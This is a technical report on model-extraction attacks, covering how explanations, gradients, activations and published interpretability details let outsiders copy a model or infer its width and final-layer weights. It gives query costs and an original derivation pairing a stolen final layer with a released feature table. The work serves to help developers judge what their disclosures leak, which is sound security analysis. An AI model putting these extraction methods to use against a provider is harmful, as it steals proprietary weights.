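Distillation uses only a model's answers. Some services also explain those answers, for example by showing which parts of an input mattered most to a decision. These explanations can make a model much easier to copy, and in the simplest case a single explanation is enough to copy the whole model. Most of the evidence comes from small models that classify images or rows of a table.

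### One explanation of a linear model

A linear model, f(x) = w · x, multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on three inputs, with secret weights of 2, −1 and 0.5. A customer who sees only the scores needs three queries to find the weights. The easiest way is to set a different input to 1 in each query and the others to 0, which gives scores of 2, −1 and 0.5.

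Many explanations start from the gradient, which lists how much the output changes per unit of change in each input. If a model scores applicants with a weighted sum of three inputs, and the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, then raising the first input by 1 always raises the score by 2. The gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) for every applicant, so one explanation reveals all three weights. With *d* inputs, one explanation replaces *d* predictions that an attacker would otherwise have to request.

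*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) starts with this example, then studies how quickly a customer could copy a more complicated model from saliency maps. Companies often use these maps to explain their image classifiers. The maps highlight the pixels that matter most, and the most basic kind is the gradient.

### Finding the hidden units of a small network

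They first studied a two-layer ReLU network with *d* inputs and *h* hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The network then multiplies each result by an output weight and adds them up:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ · x, 0),

where Aᵢ holds the input weights of unit *i* and wᵢ is its output weight.

Each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, or hyperplane, and inactive on the other. The network is linear between boundaries, so its gradient is constant there. Crossing a boundary switches one unit on or off and changes the gradient by that unit's contribution.

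For example, a network with two inputs and two hidden units might compute f(x) = 3 · max(x₁, 0) − 2 · max(x₂, 0). If an attacker moves the input in a straight line from (−1, −2) to (2, 1), the gradient starts at (0, 0), changes to (3, 0) when x₁ turns positive, and changes to (3, −2) when x₂ does. The two changes, (3, 0) and (0, −2), are the two units' contributions to the gradient.

To find a boundary, the attacker compares the gradients at the ends and the middle of a line segment and keeps a half in which the gradient changes. After enough halvings, the segment is so short that it very probably crosses only one boundary. Each search takes on the order of log *h* steps, and the attacker repeats it for each of the *h* units, so the total is on the order of *h* log *h* gradient queries. The attacker can't tell from the change in gradient which side of its boundary a unit is active on, since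 3 · max(−x₁, 0) would cause the same change of (3, 0), so the attacker uses another 2*h* ordinary predictions to find out.

An attacker needs more queries when the API returns only predictions. With *d* inputs and *h* hidden units, the network has *dh* + *h* parameters. Each prediction is one number, so the attacker needs at least on the order of *dh* predictions. Each gradient contains *d* numbers, which lowers the minimum to about *h* queries. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters, and 100 gradients with their predictions contain exactly that many numbers.

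An attacker without explanations can still estimate a gradient by changing each input slightly and watching the output. Milli and colleagues prove that this method recovers the same network with on the order of *dh* log *h* predictions. In this setting, explanations reduce the number of queries by a factor of about *d*, but the attacker could get the same information from predictions alone.

The proof assumes that each unit's input weights form a vector of length 1, that no two of these vectors point in the same direction, and that the vectors are linearly independent. The first two assumptions do not limit the result, because one can rescale or merge units without changing the function, but the third rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. *Finite Probes Suffice* shows that without such restrictions, for any finite set of test inputs, two different ReLU networks with only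 three hidden units each can agree on all of them, because a network can have a narrow bump that falls between the test inputs. Gradients at those inputs would not reveal the bump either.

A transformer's feed-forward layers usually have several times as many units as inputs, which breaks the third assumption. Milli and colleagues also left open whether their result extends to networks with one more layer.

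### Tests on image classifiers

In their experiments, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method that works on any network. They trained a copy to match either the original's predictions alone or both its predictions and its gradients. The copier had 10,000 unlabelled images and had to query the original about each one it used. They then measured the copy's accuracy on 10,000 other images. They used two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

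| Original model | Dataset | Reduction in queries from using gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network | MNIST | About 1,000 times |
| Two-layer network | MNIST | About 100 times |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST | 100 times (10 queries instead of 1,000 for 95% accuracy) |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | At least 100 times (100 queries instead of 10,000) |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | About 10 times, to reach 75% accuracy |

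VGG11 and ResNet-18, the largest networks here, showed the smallest savings. Part of the saving comes from the size of each answer, because a gradient for an MNIST image has 784 entries and a prediction has at most ten.

Smoothed gradients helped with copying the model practically as much as raw gradients did. The smoothing method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many slightly noisy versions of an image to produce a cleaner picture.

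Gradients were even more useful when the copier had no real images and sent random noise. On the MNIST convolutional network, a copy trained on ten gradient queries reached 84% accuracy, compared with 71% for one trained on 10,000 predictions. When the copier guessed the wrong kind of network, gradients still cut the number of queries tenfold for a VGG11 copy of ResNet-18 but helped very little for a ResNet-18 copy of VGG11.

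### Counterfactuals and feature importance

Later researchers have tried other kinds of explanation. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on copying models. ("SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a type of survey in computer security.)

A counterfactual explanation gives a similar input that would have received a different decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least $31,400 and rejects an applicant with $20,000. The counterfactual is that $31,400 would have been enough, which reveals the lender's secret rule. A customer who saw only decisions, and knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $100,000, would need about 17 queries to find it by halving the range each time.

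A decision tree is a sequence of such thresholds, and Oksuz and colleagues report that one attack uses counterfactuals to recover entire trees exactly. It often takes orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier method that didn't use counterfactuals, but the service must return the closest counterfactual, at least locally. Another attack copied a model trained on Adult, a census dataset. After 1,000 queries, the copy matched about 93% of the original's decisions, though the attacker knew only the separate distribution of each input. Giving customers several different counterfactuals, which makes the advice more useful, also made copying easier.

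Feature-importance explanations score each input by how much it contributed to a decision. Adding these scores as a training target raised a copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. This is one of the cleaner comparisons in the survey because the attacks with and without explanations were otherwise similar. Many other studies changed the attack method when they added explanations.

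Explanations sometimes add little. LIME and SHAP, two common feature-importance methods, helped an attacker copy simple models of tabular data but were not informative enough on images, where they scored individual pixels. In an attack called MEGEX, copying a CIFAR-10 classifier to 81% accuracy took 2.5 million queries with raw gradients and 20 million without them. SmoothGrad, which smooths the gradients, was less effective on CIFAR-10 than on simpler datasets. This qualifies the finding by Milli and colleagues that smoothing makes no difference.

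LIME works by querying the model on many variations of an input, so a customer who can get predictions can run it without the provider's help. A service that provides explanations like LIME's saves an attacker work but gives them no new kind of information. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker generates explanations this way and keeps part of the advantage of having them after the service stops providing them.

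### When an outsider can see every layer

A customer can't compute the outputs of a model's inner layers from its predictions. The 2024 attack on language models could not recover any layer before the final one. Someone who could see each layer's output would also know the next layer's input, and could solve for the weights one layer at a time.

*Finite Probes Suffice* proves that 2*q* + 1 test inputs are enough to identify the function a stack of attention layers computes from its final output alone, where *q* is the stack's number of parameters. If the attacker can also see the output of every layer, *h*(2*k* + 1) + 1 well-chosen inputs are enough for almost every stack of width *h* with *k* heads per layer. For 32 layers with a width of 4,096 and 32 heads each, that is about 266,000 inputs instead of 4.3 billion, and the smaller number doesn't grow with the number of layers. The steps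 for recovering a layer with one head are much the same as those for recovering a single head from final outputs.

For ordinary networks with a smooth activation function such as tanh, access to each layer's output also almost always lets an attacker determine the weights themselves, which final outputs alone can't do however many queries the attacker makes. If a layer computes tanh(**W**x + **b**) and the attacker knows both x and the result, undoing the tanh leaves linear equations for **W** and **b**. The number of inputs needed is one more than the width of the widest layer.

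The theorem for attention leaves out the feed-forward layers and normalisation that real transformers have, and it assumes the attacker can send any vectors they like. The gains in the same paper's experiments are much smaller. The task there was to predict properties of small networks, such as their accuracy, from their responses. Access to the hidden layers often gave equally good predictions with half as many inputs.

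### Training on a language model's internals

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have copied a closed language model using exposed activations, features or attributions. Oksuz and colleagues, who searched for studies up to August 2026, found little mature work on text or language models. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which introduces a new kind of sparse autoencoder, mentions reverse-engineering proprietary models as a possible misuse of such tools but does not test this.

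The closest evidence comes from researchers who distilled models whose weights they already had. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the teacher and smaller Llama 3 models as students. They relied on earlier interpretability research that had identified circuits, small sets of attention heads that account for most of a model's performance on a task. The two tasks were to remember which object is in which box and to work out what a character in a story believes.

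The researchers paired each head in the student's circuit with a teacher head by switching heads off one at a time and comparing the effects on accuracy. They then trained the student to give the teacher's answers and its heads to imitate their partners. If a teacher head responds similarly to two prompts and differently to a third, its partner should do the same. This comparison works even when the two models have different widths.

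| Training of the 3-billion-parameter student | Objects in boxes | Characters' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 58% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights trained | 78% | 63% |
| Teacher's answers, only circuit heads trained | 77% | 62% |
| Teacher's answers and activations of matched heads | 82% | 65% |
| Teacher's answers and activations of randomly paired heads | 63% | 49% |
| *Teacher's own score* | *85%* | *76%* |

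Activations from the right heads raised accuracy by two to four percentage points over ordinary distillation. Without those activations, knowing where the circuit was did not raise accuracy (third row), but it let the researchers train far fewer heads. This matters for disclosure because an interpretability paper can describe a circuit without releasing any activations. However, this is only one experiment on two narrow tasks, and Wadhwa and colleagues still recommend standard distillation for building a generally capable small model.

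*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports a gain of similar size. Students that matched the hidden vectors of Qwen3-8B scored 2–3% higher on a test of common sense than students that matched only its logits. But the researchers built these students from the teacher's own layers, which an outsider would not have.

A rival with a different kind of model would find activations harder to use. Swift and Psounis (2026) explain in *RAPID* that researchers usually distil activations only within a model family because, unlike training on answers, the method requires both models to split text into the same tokens. A difference in width is less of a problem. Swift and Psounis shrank the teacher's activations with random matrices, and their students did about as well as those trained with learned matrices.

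*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a way around both restrictions. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on the teacher's hidden vectors and used the probes' predictions as training labels. These labels improved the students, which never saw the hidden vectors and could have any architecture. Training the probes still requires access to the hidden vectors.

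### Fixed publications and interactive services

In all 13 studies of model copying that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, the attacker either queried a service that explained its answers or derived explanations from the model's predictions. None tested whether someone could copy a model from a fixed publication.

The most efficient attacks choose each query based on the previous answer, which someone reading a published paper can't do. An attacker searching for hidden units, for example, repeatedly requests the gradient at the midpoint of whichever segment remains. The reader gets only a fixed selection of examples, often rounded or reduced to a picture. Exact recovery usually needs precise numbers, although approximate copying can tolerate some noise. In one image experiment, slightly altering the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

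A paper also contains very few numbers compared with a language model. Printing 100 complete hidden vectors from an 8-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096 would disclose 409,600 numbers, about 0.005% of the number of weights. By the counting argument, almost all the weights would remain undetermined. The paper would still reveal simpler secrets, such as the model's width, which can be read from a single vector.

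The counting argument isn't reassuring for downloadable tools, because a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features for a model of that width would contain about 139 billion numbers in its decoder alone. Those numbers describe directions in the model's activations, not its weights, and nobody has shown how to recover the weights from them. To run the autoencoder on new text, a rival would also need the model's hidden vectors, which ordinary APIs don't return. But a developer can't withdraw a downloaded file the way it can limit or shut down a service.

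An interactive service that returned a language model's activations or gradients for customers' own prompts would come much closer to the conditions in the experiments. It might even help someone copy the model more than explanations help with copying image classifiers. A customer can estimate an image classifier's gradients with ordinary queries by changing pixels slightly, but has no comparable method for a language model because tokens can't be changed slightly.

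Embedding models, which turn a text into a vector so that search engines can find texts with similar meanings, can be cheap to copy. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (Tamber, Xian and Lin, 2024) collected vectors from commercial models sold by OpenAI and Cohere and trained small open models to reproduce them, using up to 8.7 million texts and spending less than $300. On a broad set of search tests, the best copy of Cohere's model scored 47.1 to the original's 52.8, and the best copy of OpenAI's scored 46.7 to the original's 52.5. These vectors are a model's final output, so the experiment doesn't show what access to hidden layers would add.

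Outside auditors may need the kind of interactive access that makes copying easier. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) proposes research APIs that would let auditors run interpretability methods on a model without receiving its weights. It says that sharing a small subset of weights is unlikely to be a significant risk, but that sharing the products of weights and activations may let someone reconstruct the parameters. For example, an auditor who knows that an activation is 0.5 and its product with a weight is 1.5 can work out that the weight is 3. The paper also suggests that auditors could work in a secure research environment on the developer's premises, where they could study the model more freely with less risk that someone reconstructs it.

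## How to measure what a disclosure adds

Researchers measured how much explanations help an attacker copy a model by counting the queries needed with and without them. A developer can make the same comparison for an interpretability paper, but must first decide what a rival might learn from it.

### The procedure

The calculation has four steps:

1. Name the fact, the rival's access to the model, and how accurate the rival's answer has to be.
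2. Find the cheapest way to learn the fact through queries alone.
3. Find the cheapest way to learn it with the disclosure, counting any queries the rival would still have to make.
4. Subtract the cost with the disclosure from the cost without it.

How much a disclosure adds depends heavily on which fact a rival wants. Suppose a paper states a model's width. This adds little for a rival who only wants to know roughly how big the model is, because they can already estimate its parameter count to within a factor of about three by asking it 1,400 obscure questions. It adds much more for a rival who wants the exact width, since they have no other cheap way to get it in late 2026.

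A disclosure is redundant if it saves an attacker almost no queries. For example, a paper reporting that a model refuses more medical questions than its predecessor would be redundant, because any customer could find this out by querying both models. If the disclosure clearly saves queries, it makes the fact easier to learn. If the disclosure reveals a fact that no amount of querying could, the savings can't be calculated, because there is no number of queries to compare against.

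A developer who concludes that queries can't reveal the disclosed information should say whether this has been proved or whether there is just no known method. Carlini and colleagues proved that queries can't determine a transformer's final layer exactly, so that conclusion will last. A developer who said before 2024 that queries couldn't reveal a model's width, because no method was known, would have been wrong.

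A developer's statement of a number can also be more informative than a measurement of it, because the statement removes most of the doubt about whether the provider has padded the final layer.

### Marginal risk and marginal leakage

This reasoning comes from the debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that critics should judge these models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology. For example, an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but it adds little risk if a web search finds the same information.

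The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk without open models and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities but considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images, because users could fine-tune a model to depict a specific person.

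*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends comparing each open release with existing tools and closed models. It adds that most current evaluations still don't do this systematically.

Misuse usually takes several steps, and someone can often interrupt it. For example, a spam filter can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. But once a rival has learned a leaked detail, such as a model's width, nobody can take it back, so there is little to assess in the two steps about defences after the developer has published.

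The developer also controls much of the baseline for leakage, whereas no AI company controls what information about pathogens is on the internet. For example, OpenAI decides whether its API accepts logit bias. When it restricts that setting, rivals can learn less from queries, so the same publication adds more to what they could already learn.

A leak is also not harmful in itself, because a rival may gain nothing from the leaked fact. The procedure gives only the cost of learning that fact. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of openness against the risks. Marginal leakage has the same limitation.

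Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even if each one looks acceptable. Leakage could compound in the same way. If a developer treats its earlier papers as part of what rivals already know, each new paper may add little, and no single assessment will measure the total. It is safer to compare the new paper with everything already public, and also to compare the whole series with API queries alone.

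### The price of a width in 2024 and 2026

In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues found the exact widths of two GPT-3.5 models for $200 and $800. If OpenAI had published both numbers then, a rival would have saved $1,000 and some programming work.

OpenAI then tightened its API. The slower attack, which needs only logit bias, costs about ten times as much, or $2,000 and $8,000 for the same two models. Without logit bias, a rival has to use NightVision, which takes a median of 400 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that costs $400,000.

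Real prices are higher for output tokens than for input tokens. Each of NightVision's 10 billion queries produces one output token, so the total splits into 390 billion input tokens and 10 billion output tokens. The table uses OpenAI's standard prices for its *Flagship models* in late November 2026.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of 10 billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $44,000 |
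| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $440,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $880,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $4.4 million |

These figures cover only the price of the tokens, and the attack might not work on any of the four models. It is unclear whether they return logprobs. Ellis and colleagues also turned off reasoning on the Qwen models that allowed it, so that the first token came directly from the model's prediction for the prompt. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" but no way to turn reasoning off, so the Astra figure is hypothetical.

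Billing could also change the cost considerably. On average, about 31 of the 40 tokens in each query were standing instructions. If a provider didn't charge for these, the cost at Terra's prices would fall to about $130,000. According to OpenAI's *Pricing*, batch processing cost about half the standard rate for most models in September 2026. Ellis and colleagues tested no model wider than 4,096, and a wider one would cost more because it would need more queries.

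Using an old model makes it possible to compare costs without relying on new prices. In September 2026, OpenAI still listed gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 at $1 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. Finding that model's width had cost $800. At the listed rates, NightVision's median budget would cost about $410,000, roughly 500 times as much.

The result would also be worse, because NightVision's average error is 23%. Under NightVision's assumption that widths are multiples of 128, there are 15 possible widths within 23% of a true width of 4,096. A rival who only needs an estimate that rough would save several hundred thousand dollars by reading the width in a paper. If the rival needs the exact width, no query method is reliable at any tested budget, so they would learn something from the paper that they couldn't learn from queries.

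The same published number became more valuable because OpenAI changed its API. A developer that expects to tighten its API during a model's lifetime should also measure leakage against the tighter version.

### Combining a feature table with a stolen layer

A disclosure and a set of queries can reveal more together than either does alone. The derivation below is original to this report, and nobody appears to have tried it on a real model.

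Suppose a developer has trained a sparse autoencoder on its model. Let **D** be the feature dictionary, a matrix in which each column is one feature's direction and has *h* entries. When a feature becomes more active, it adds a multiple of its direction to the hidden vector, and the final layer, **W**, turns that addition into a change in every token's logit. This is the feature's direct effect, which leaves out anything the layers in between do in response. A table of these effects, with a row for each token and a column for each feature, is

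**E** = **W** · **D**.

Such a table is useful to readers because the tokens that a feature promotes help to show what it means.

In the 2024 attack, every column of the logit matrix was **W** times a hidden vector. Every column of **E** is **W** times a feature direction, so a rival with the complete table can learn the same things without sending any queries. The table's rank is the model's width, and its columns determine **W** up to the unknown matrix **G**. For a width of 4,096, the effects of about 4,100 features on about 4,100 tokens would reveal the width, as long as the features point in enough independent directions.

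A shorter table might list only the 20 tokens that each feature affects most. That alone doesn't reveal the layer, however many features the table covers, because each feature adds 20 known numbers and 4,096 unknown ones.

That changes if the developer also releases **D** in the model's own coordinates, the ones in which it stores **W**. A rival who has carried out the 2024 attack holds **W̃** = **W** · **G**. Let **M** be the inverse of **G**, so that **W** = **W̃** · **M**. The effect of feature *j* on token *i* is then

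E_ij = w̃_i · **M** · d_j,

where w̃_i is the token's row in the stolen layer and d_j is the feature's direction. The rival knows everything in this equation except **M**, and the equation is linear in the entries of **M**. Since **M** has *h*² entries, *h*² independent entries of the table determine it, and therefore **G** and **W** too. For a width of 4,096, that is about 16.8 million table entries, or 20 tokens for each of some 840,000 features.

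In the toy model with a width of 2, for example, the stolen rows for the four tokens were (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). Suppose the developer releases two feature directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1), with their effects on the first two tokens only. The first feature changes those tokens' logits by 1 and 0, and the second changes them by 1 and 1. These four numbers give four equations, and the only solution is the matrix **M** with rows (−0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, −0.2). Multiplying the stolen rows by **M** gives the true final layer, including the rows (1, 1) and (2, −1) for the two tokens whose effects the developer did not release.

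Queries alone cannot recover **W** exactly because they determine it only up to a rotation. An attacker could recover **W** from the table and the dictionary without queries, but would need many more entries. Each token's row in **W** has 4,096 unknown numbers, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require about 410 million entries. The stolen layer reduces this by a factor of 24 because it already shows how the rows relate to one another.

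Several complications affect the count:

- The equations must be independent. If every feature listed the same 20 tokens, at most 81,920 of the equations would be, so the listed tokens have to vary.
- Many models multiply each entry of the hidden vector by a learned weight just before the final layer. Carlini and colleagues merge these weights into **W**. If the developer's table leaves them out, **M** absorbs the difference and the number of unknowns stays the same.
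- Normalisation also divides the hidden vector by an amount that varies with the prompt. A fixed table has to ignore this or use an average, which may leave the overall scale of **W** unknown. LayerNorm removes one direction as well, and this can leave *h* of the unknowns undetermined.
- If the developer has rescaled each feature's effects by an undisclosed amount, every feature adds one unknown. With 20 tokens each, the rival would then need about 883,000 features, and the overall scale would remain unknown.
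- The rival's logits are centred, meaning that each set has its average subtracted. If the table isn't centred in the same way, this adds *h* unknowns, a tiny number beside 16.8 million.

Rounding is probably the biggest obstacle. A table printed to two decimal places has a small error in every entry, and the stolen layer has errors of its own. These errors may hide parts of **M** that affect the listed entries only weakly. More entries would help, but nobody knows how many a real model would require.

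The layout of the table also affects how much computation a rival needs. A complete block of 4,096 features by 4,096 tokens contains 16.8 million entries, and a rival could solve it on an ordinary computer by inverting two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. If the same number of entries is scattered across 840,000 features, the rival must solve one system with 16.8 million unknowns. Solving it directly would take about 3 × 10²¹ operations and more than two petabytes of memory.

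The exact final layer has little known use by itself. But if the developer trained the autoencoder on the vectors that enter this layer, the rival could turn a full set of logits into one of those vectors, in the right coordinates, and run the downloaded autoencoder on it, which normally requires access to the model's internals. This would be slow, because a full set of logits took about 25,000 queries per prompt even in early 2024. And no known attack recovers the layer from a model that doesn't accept logit bias, so the rival would again need 410 million entries.

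A developer that has already released the dictionary **D** should therefore assess a new table as if the rival has both **D** and, where the API allows it, the stolen layer. The 20-token table would look harmless if assessed alone.

### Choosing a unit

So far this report has measured attacks in dollars, queries or table entries. A developer comparing several possible publications might want a single scale, but no obvious one works for width, weights, capability and research insight alike.

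The dollar cost of learning a fact can be very different from the fact's value. A rough estimate of a model's width may cost $440,000 in late 2026, while a few thousand answers for training a student model cost tens of dollars. Measured in dollars, publishing the width would leak thousands of times as much as publishing the answers, although a company building a competing product would probably prefer the answers. The dollar figure also varies by a factor of 100 between OpenAI's cheapest and most expensive flagship models.

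Query counts aren't affected by price changes, and they give some idea of how likely the provider is to notice the attack. But they treat a five-character prompt with a one-token reply the same as a request that returns pages of worked reasoning. NightVision's 10 billion queries are about 66 times the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, yet they reveal only the model's approximate width.

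The natural unit for weights is the number of parameters a disclosure determines. In a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the 2024 attack determines about 393 million of the final layer's 410 million numbers, and the feature table could supply the other 17 million. But a model's width scores zero on this measure, because it is not a parameter. Distillation also scores zero, and so does a training method that could improve every model a rival builds.

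The number of months a disclosure saves a rival is the measure closest to what developers worry about, and it could in principle account for research insight. But nobody can observe how quickly the same rival would have progressed without the disclosure. US agencies and people familiar with Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation has helped, even though it has allegedly gone on for two years. The number of months saved also depends on the rival's computing power, and it is a poor measure of what a disclosure gives someone who wants a faithful copy in order to plan an attack on the original.

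| Unit | Width | Final-layer weights | Capability | Research insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | About $440,000 for a rough estimate at Terra's prices | No known route without logit bias | Tens of dollars for a few thousand answers | No general price |
| Queries | About 10 billion | About 1.5 billion, with logit bias | 10,000 in some experiments, 151 million in one alleged campaign | Often impossible to learn this way |
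| Parameters determined | 0 | 393 million | 0 | 0 |
| Months saved | Probably few | None known | Disputed | Possibly many, for a rival able to use it |

It makes more sense to assess each kind of secret separately, in the unit that suits it, and to state the rival's access, the accuracy and the date. For a model's width, a developer might write that in November 2026, publication gives a rival who gets one logprob per token the exact number instead of an estimate that would cost $440,000 and be off by 23% on average. For a research insight, a written judgement of who could use it, and how soon they would probably have found it themselves, is more honest than a number.

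## What published studies of closed models have added

In May and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a large interpretability study of a model they were selling. OpenAI's largest sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million features, about half as many as Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet. Both companies explained their methods and showed the public many features, but neither published its closed model's feature dictionary, which would have revealed the model's width.

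How much a study reveals about a model's architecture and weights depends on what it releases. A described method reveals the least. Selected examples of features reveal slightly more, followed by partial lists of the tokens that features promote, a downloadable dictionary, and a service that lets outsiders read or change activations. The order is almost reversed for research insight, because a rival can apply a described method to its own models, where a dictionary made for someone else's model is of little use.

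### Described methods

Before 2024, researchers had tried sparse autoencoders mainly on small language models, and it was unclear whether they would work on large ones. Templeton and colleagues showed that they do. A rival could not have learned this by querying Claude, no matter how many times, and knowing it makes an expensive experiment less risky. Templeton and colleagues also reported that as the budget for training a sparse autoencoder grows, the best number of features rises somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

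In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) built directly on Anthropic's published work. They took parts of their training procedure from a 2023 Anthropic paper and searched for relevant features with a method based partly on that of Templeton and colleagues. They also improved on Anthropic's results, with only 7% of the features in their largest autoencoder dead, or never active, compared with about 65% in Anthropic's. They did this mainly by starting each feature with matching encoder and decoder directions, and by training the dead features to predict whatever the others had missed.

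Anthropic's May 2024 paper probably saved OpenAI little time, because OpenAI published its own study only 16 days later and must already have done most of the work. Anthropic's earlier papers probably helped more.

Gao and colleagues also published a formula that predicts an autoencoder's error on GPT-4 from its number of features and how many of them are active at once. With 32 active features per token, the predicted error is about 42% of the variation in the activations for 131,072 features and 30% for 16.8 million. It never falls below about 20%, however many features the autoencoder has. A rival could use these figures to plan an autoencoder for its own model. The formula may also reveal something about GPT-4's size, since larger models in the same family needed more features to reach the same error. An outsider would need similar formulas for related models of known size to estimate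 it.

The next major method spread in the same way. Anthropic (2025) described how to trace circuits in a language model by identifying its features and then working out how they interact to produce an answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have since replicated and extended this work with researchers from Google DeepMind (a direct competitor), Decode, EleutherAI and Goodfire.

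These methods help people understand models, and they are becoming more useful for building better ones. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on safety problems in current models, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and anticipating how training will shape a model. A competitor could use the same methods to fix its own products.

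### Selected examples of features

Templeton and colleagues illustrated each feature with passages of text, coloured to show how strongly each token activated it. One feature responds to division by zero, invalid inputs and a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers turned the feature up, Claude reported an error in correct code. When they turned it down, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

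Any customer could have established that Claude recognises bugs, but not that a single direction responds to such different errors, or that changing it changes what Claude does about them. Another feature represents addition in a similar way. When that feature was turned up, Claude said that a function that multiplies 1 by 2 returns 3.

OpenAI published a website where visitors can browse GPT-4 features and the documents that activate them. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes one feature for phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. The website shows many more features than a paper could, but OpenAI still chose which examples to display. These examples don't include the features' directions, so they don't reveal the model's width.

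These findings are also less certain than a measurement of a model's width. OpenAI warned that many features remained hard to interpret and that it had no good way to check its interpretations. A rival who reads that GPT-4 has a feature for human flaws has therefore learned only a plausible hypothesis about the model.

### Details that could reveal the architecture

The larger risk with examples and methods is that a minor detail could reveal the architecture. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet's width only as "D" and described the layer they studied only as halfway through the model.

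Gao and colleagues were slightly more specific, saying that they studied a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. If that fraction is exact, GPT-4's number of layers is a multiple of six, which leaves 14 possibilities between 60 and 140. For GPT-2 small, an open model with 12 layers, they used layer 8 and described it as three-quarters of the way through. That is exact if they counted from zero, because layer 8 is then the ninth layer. But they used the five-sixths figure for a whole series of models, so it may be rounded. No published query attack could measure GPT-4's depth in 2024, so even this weak hint counts as leakage.

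Training settings can reveal more. Gao and colleagues set the number of dead features used in their extra training term to a power of two close to half the model's width. For GPT-2 small, whose width is 768, they used 512. If a developer followed this rule for a closed model and published a setting of 4,096, a reader could infer a width between about 6,144 and 12,288.

Plots of computing power could reveal the width too. Training a simple sparse autoencoder takes about

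12 × width × number of features × number of training tokens

arithmetic operations. Gao and colleagues published the last two numbers for their largest GPT-4 autoencoder, which had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens. Anyone who also learned the total number of operations could estimate the width. The estimate would be rough, because OpenAI's software skips much of the arithmetic and in theory cuts the total by up to a factor of six. This may be one reason why Templeton and colleagues left the units off certain plots. Ratios are safer. Gao and colleagues report, for example, that replacing GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's approximations made it perform like a model trained with 10% of the computing power, which doesn't reveal how much computing power GPT-4 took.

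The labels given to features and neurons can also reveal a model's size. Templeton and colleagues labelled the Golden Gate Bridge feature "34M/31164353", which gives its position in their dictionary but nothing about Claude. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study of an open model, uses the label "L28 n2760" for neuron 2,760 in layer 28. For a closed model, that label would show that the model has at least 28 layers. If a developer published the numbers of 100 randomly chosen neurons from one layer, the highest would usually be within a few percent of the layer's total, and adding 1% to it would give a good estimate. The model's width is often a simple fraction of that total.

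The value of all these hints depends on what a rival could have learned through queries at the time. In May 2024, nobody had published a way to measure the width of a Claude model, but OpenAI's API still allowed the slower attack that uses logit bias alone. If GPT-4 had the same width as GPT-3 (12,288), that attack would have taken about 560 million queries. Publishing the width of an OpenAI model would therefore have saved a rival a large but calculable expense, while publishing the width of a Claude model would have given a rival information that no known attack could provide.

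### Lists of promoted tokens

A feature or neuron affects the model's output by making some tokens more likely. A list of these tokens can show what a neuron does when examples of the text that activates it don't. Shone and Dunlap found that neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron had not mentioned John.

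A short list of this kind would leak little about a closed model's architecture or weights unless the developer had also released the dictionary.

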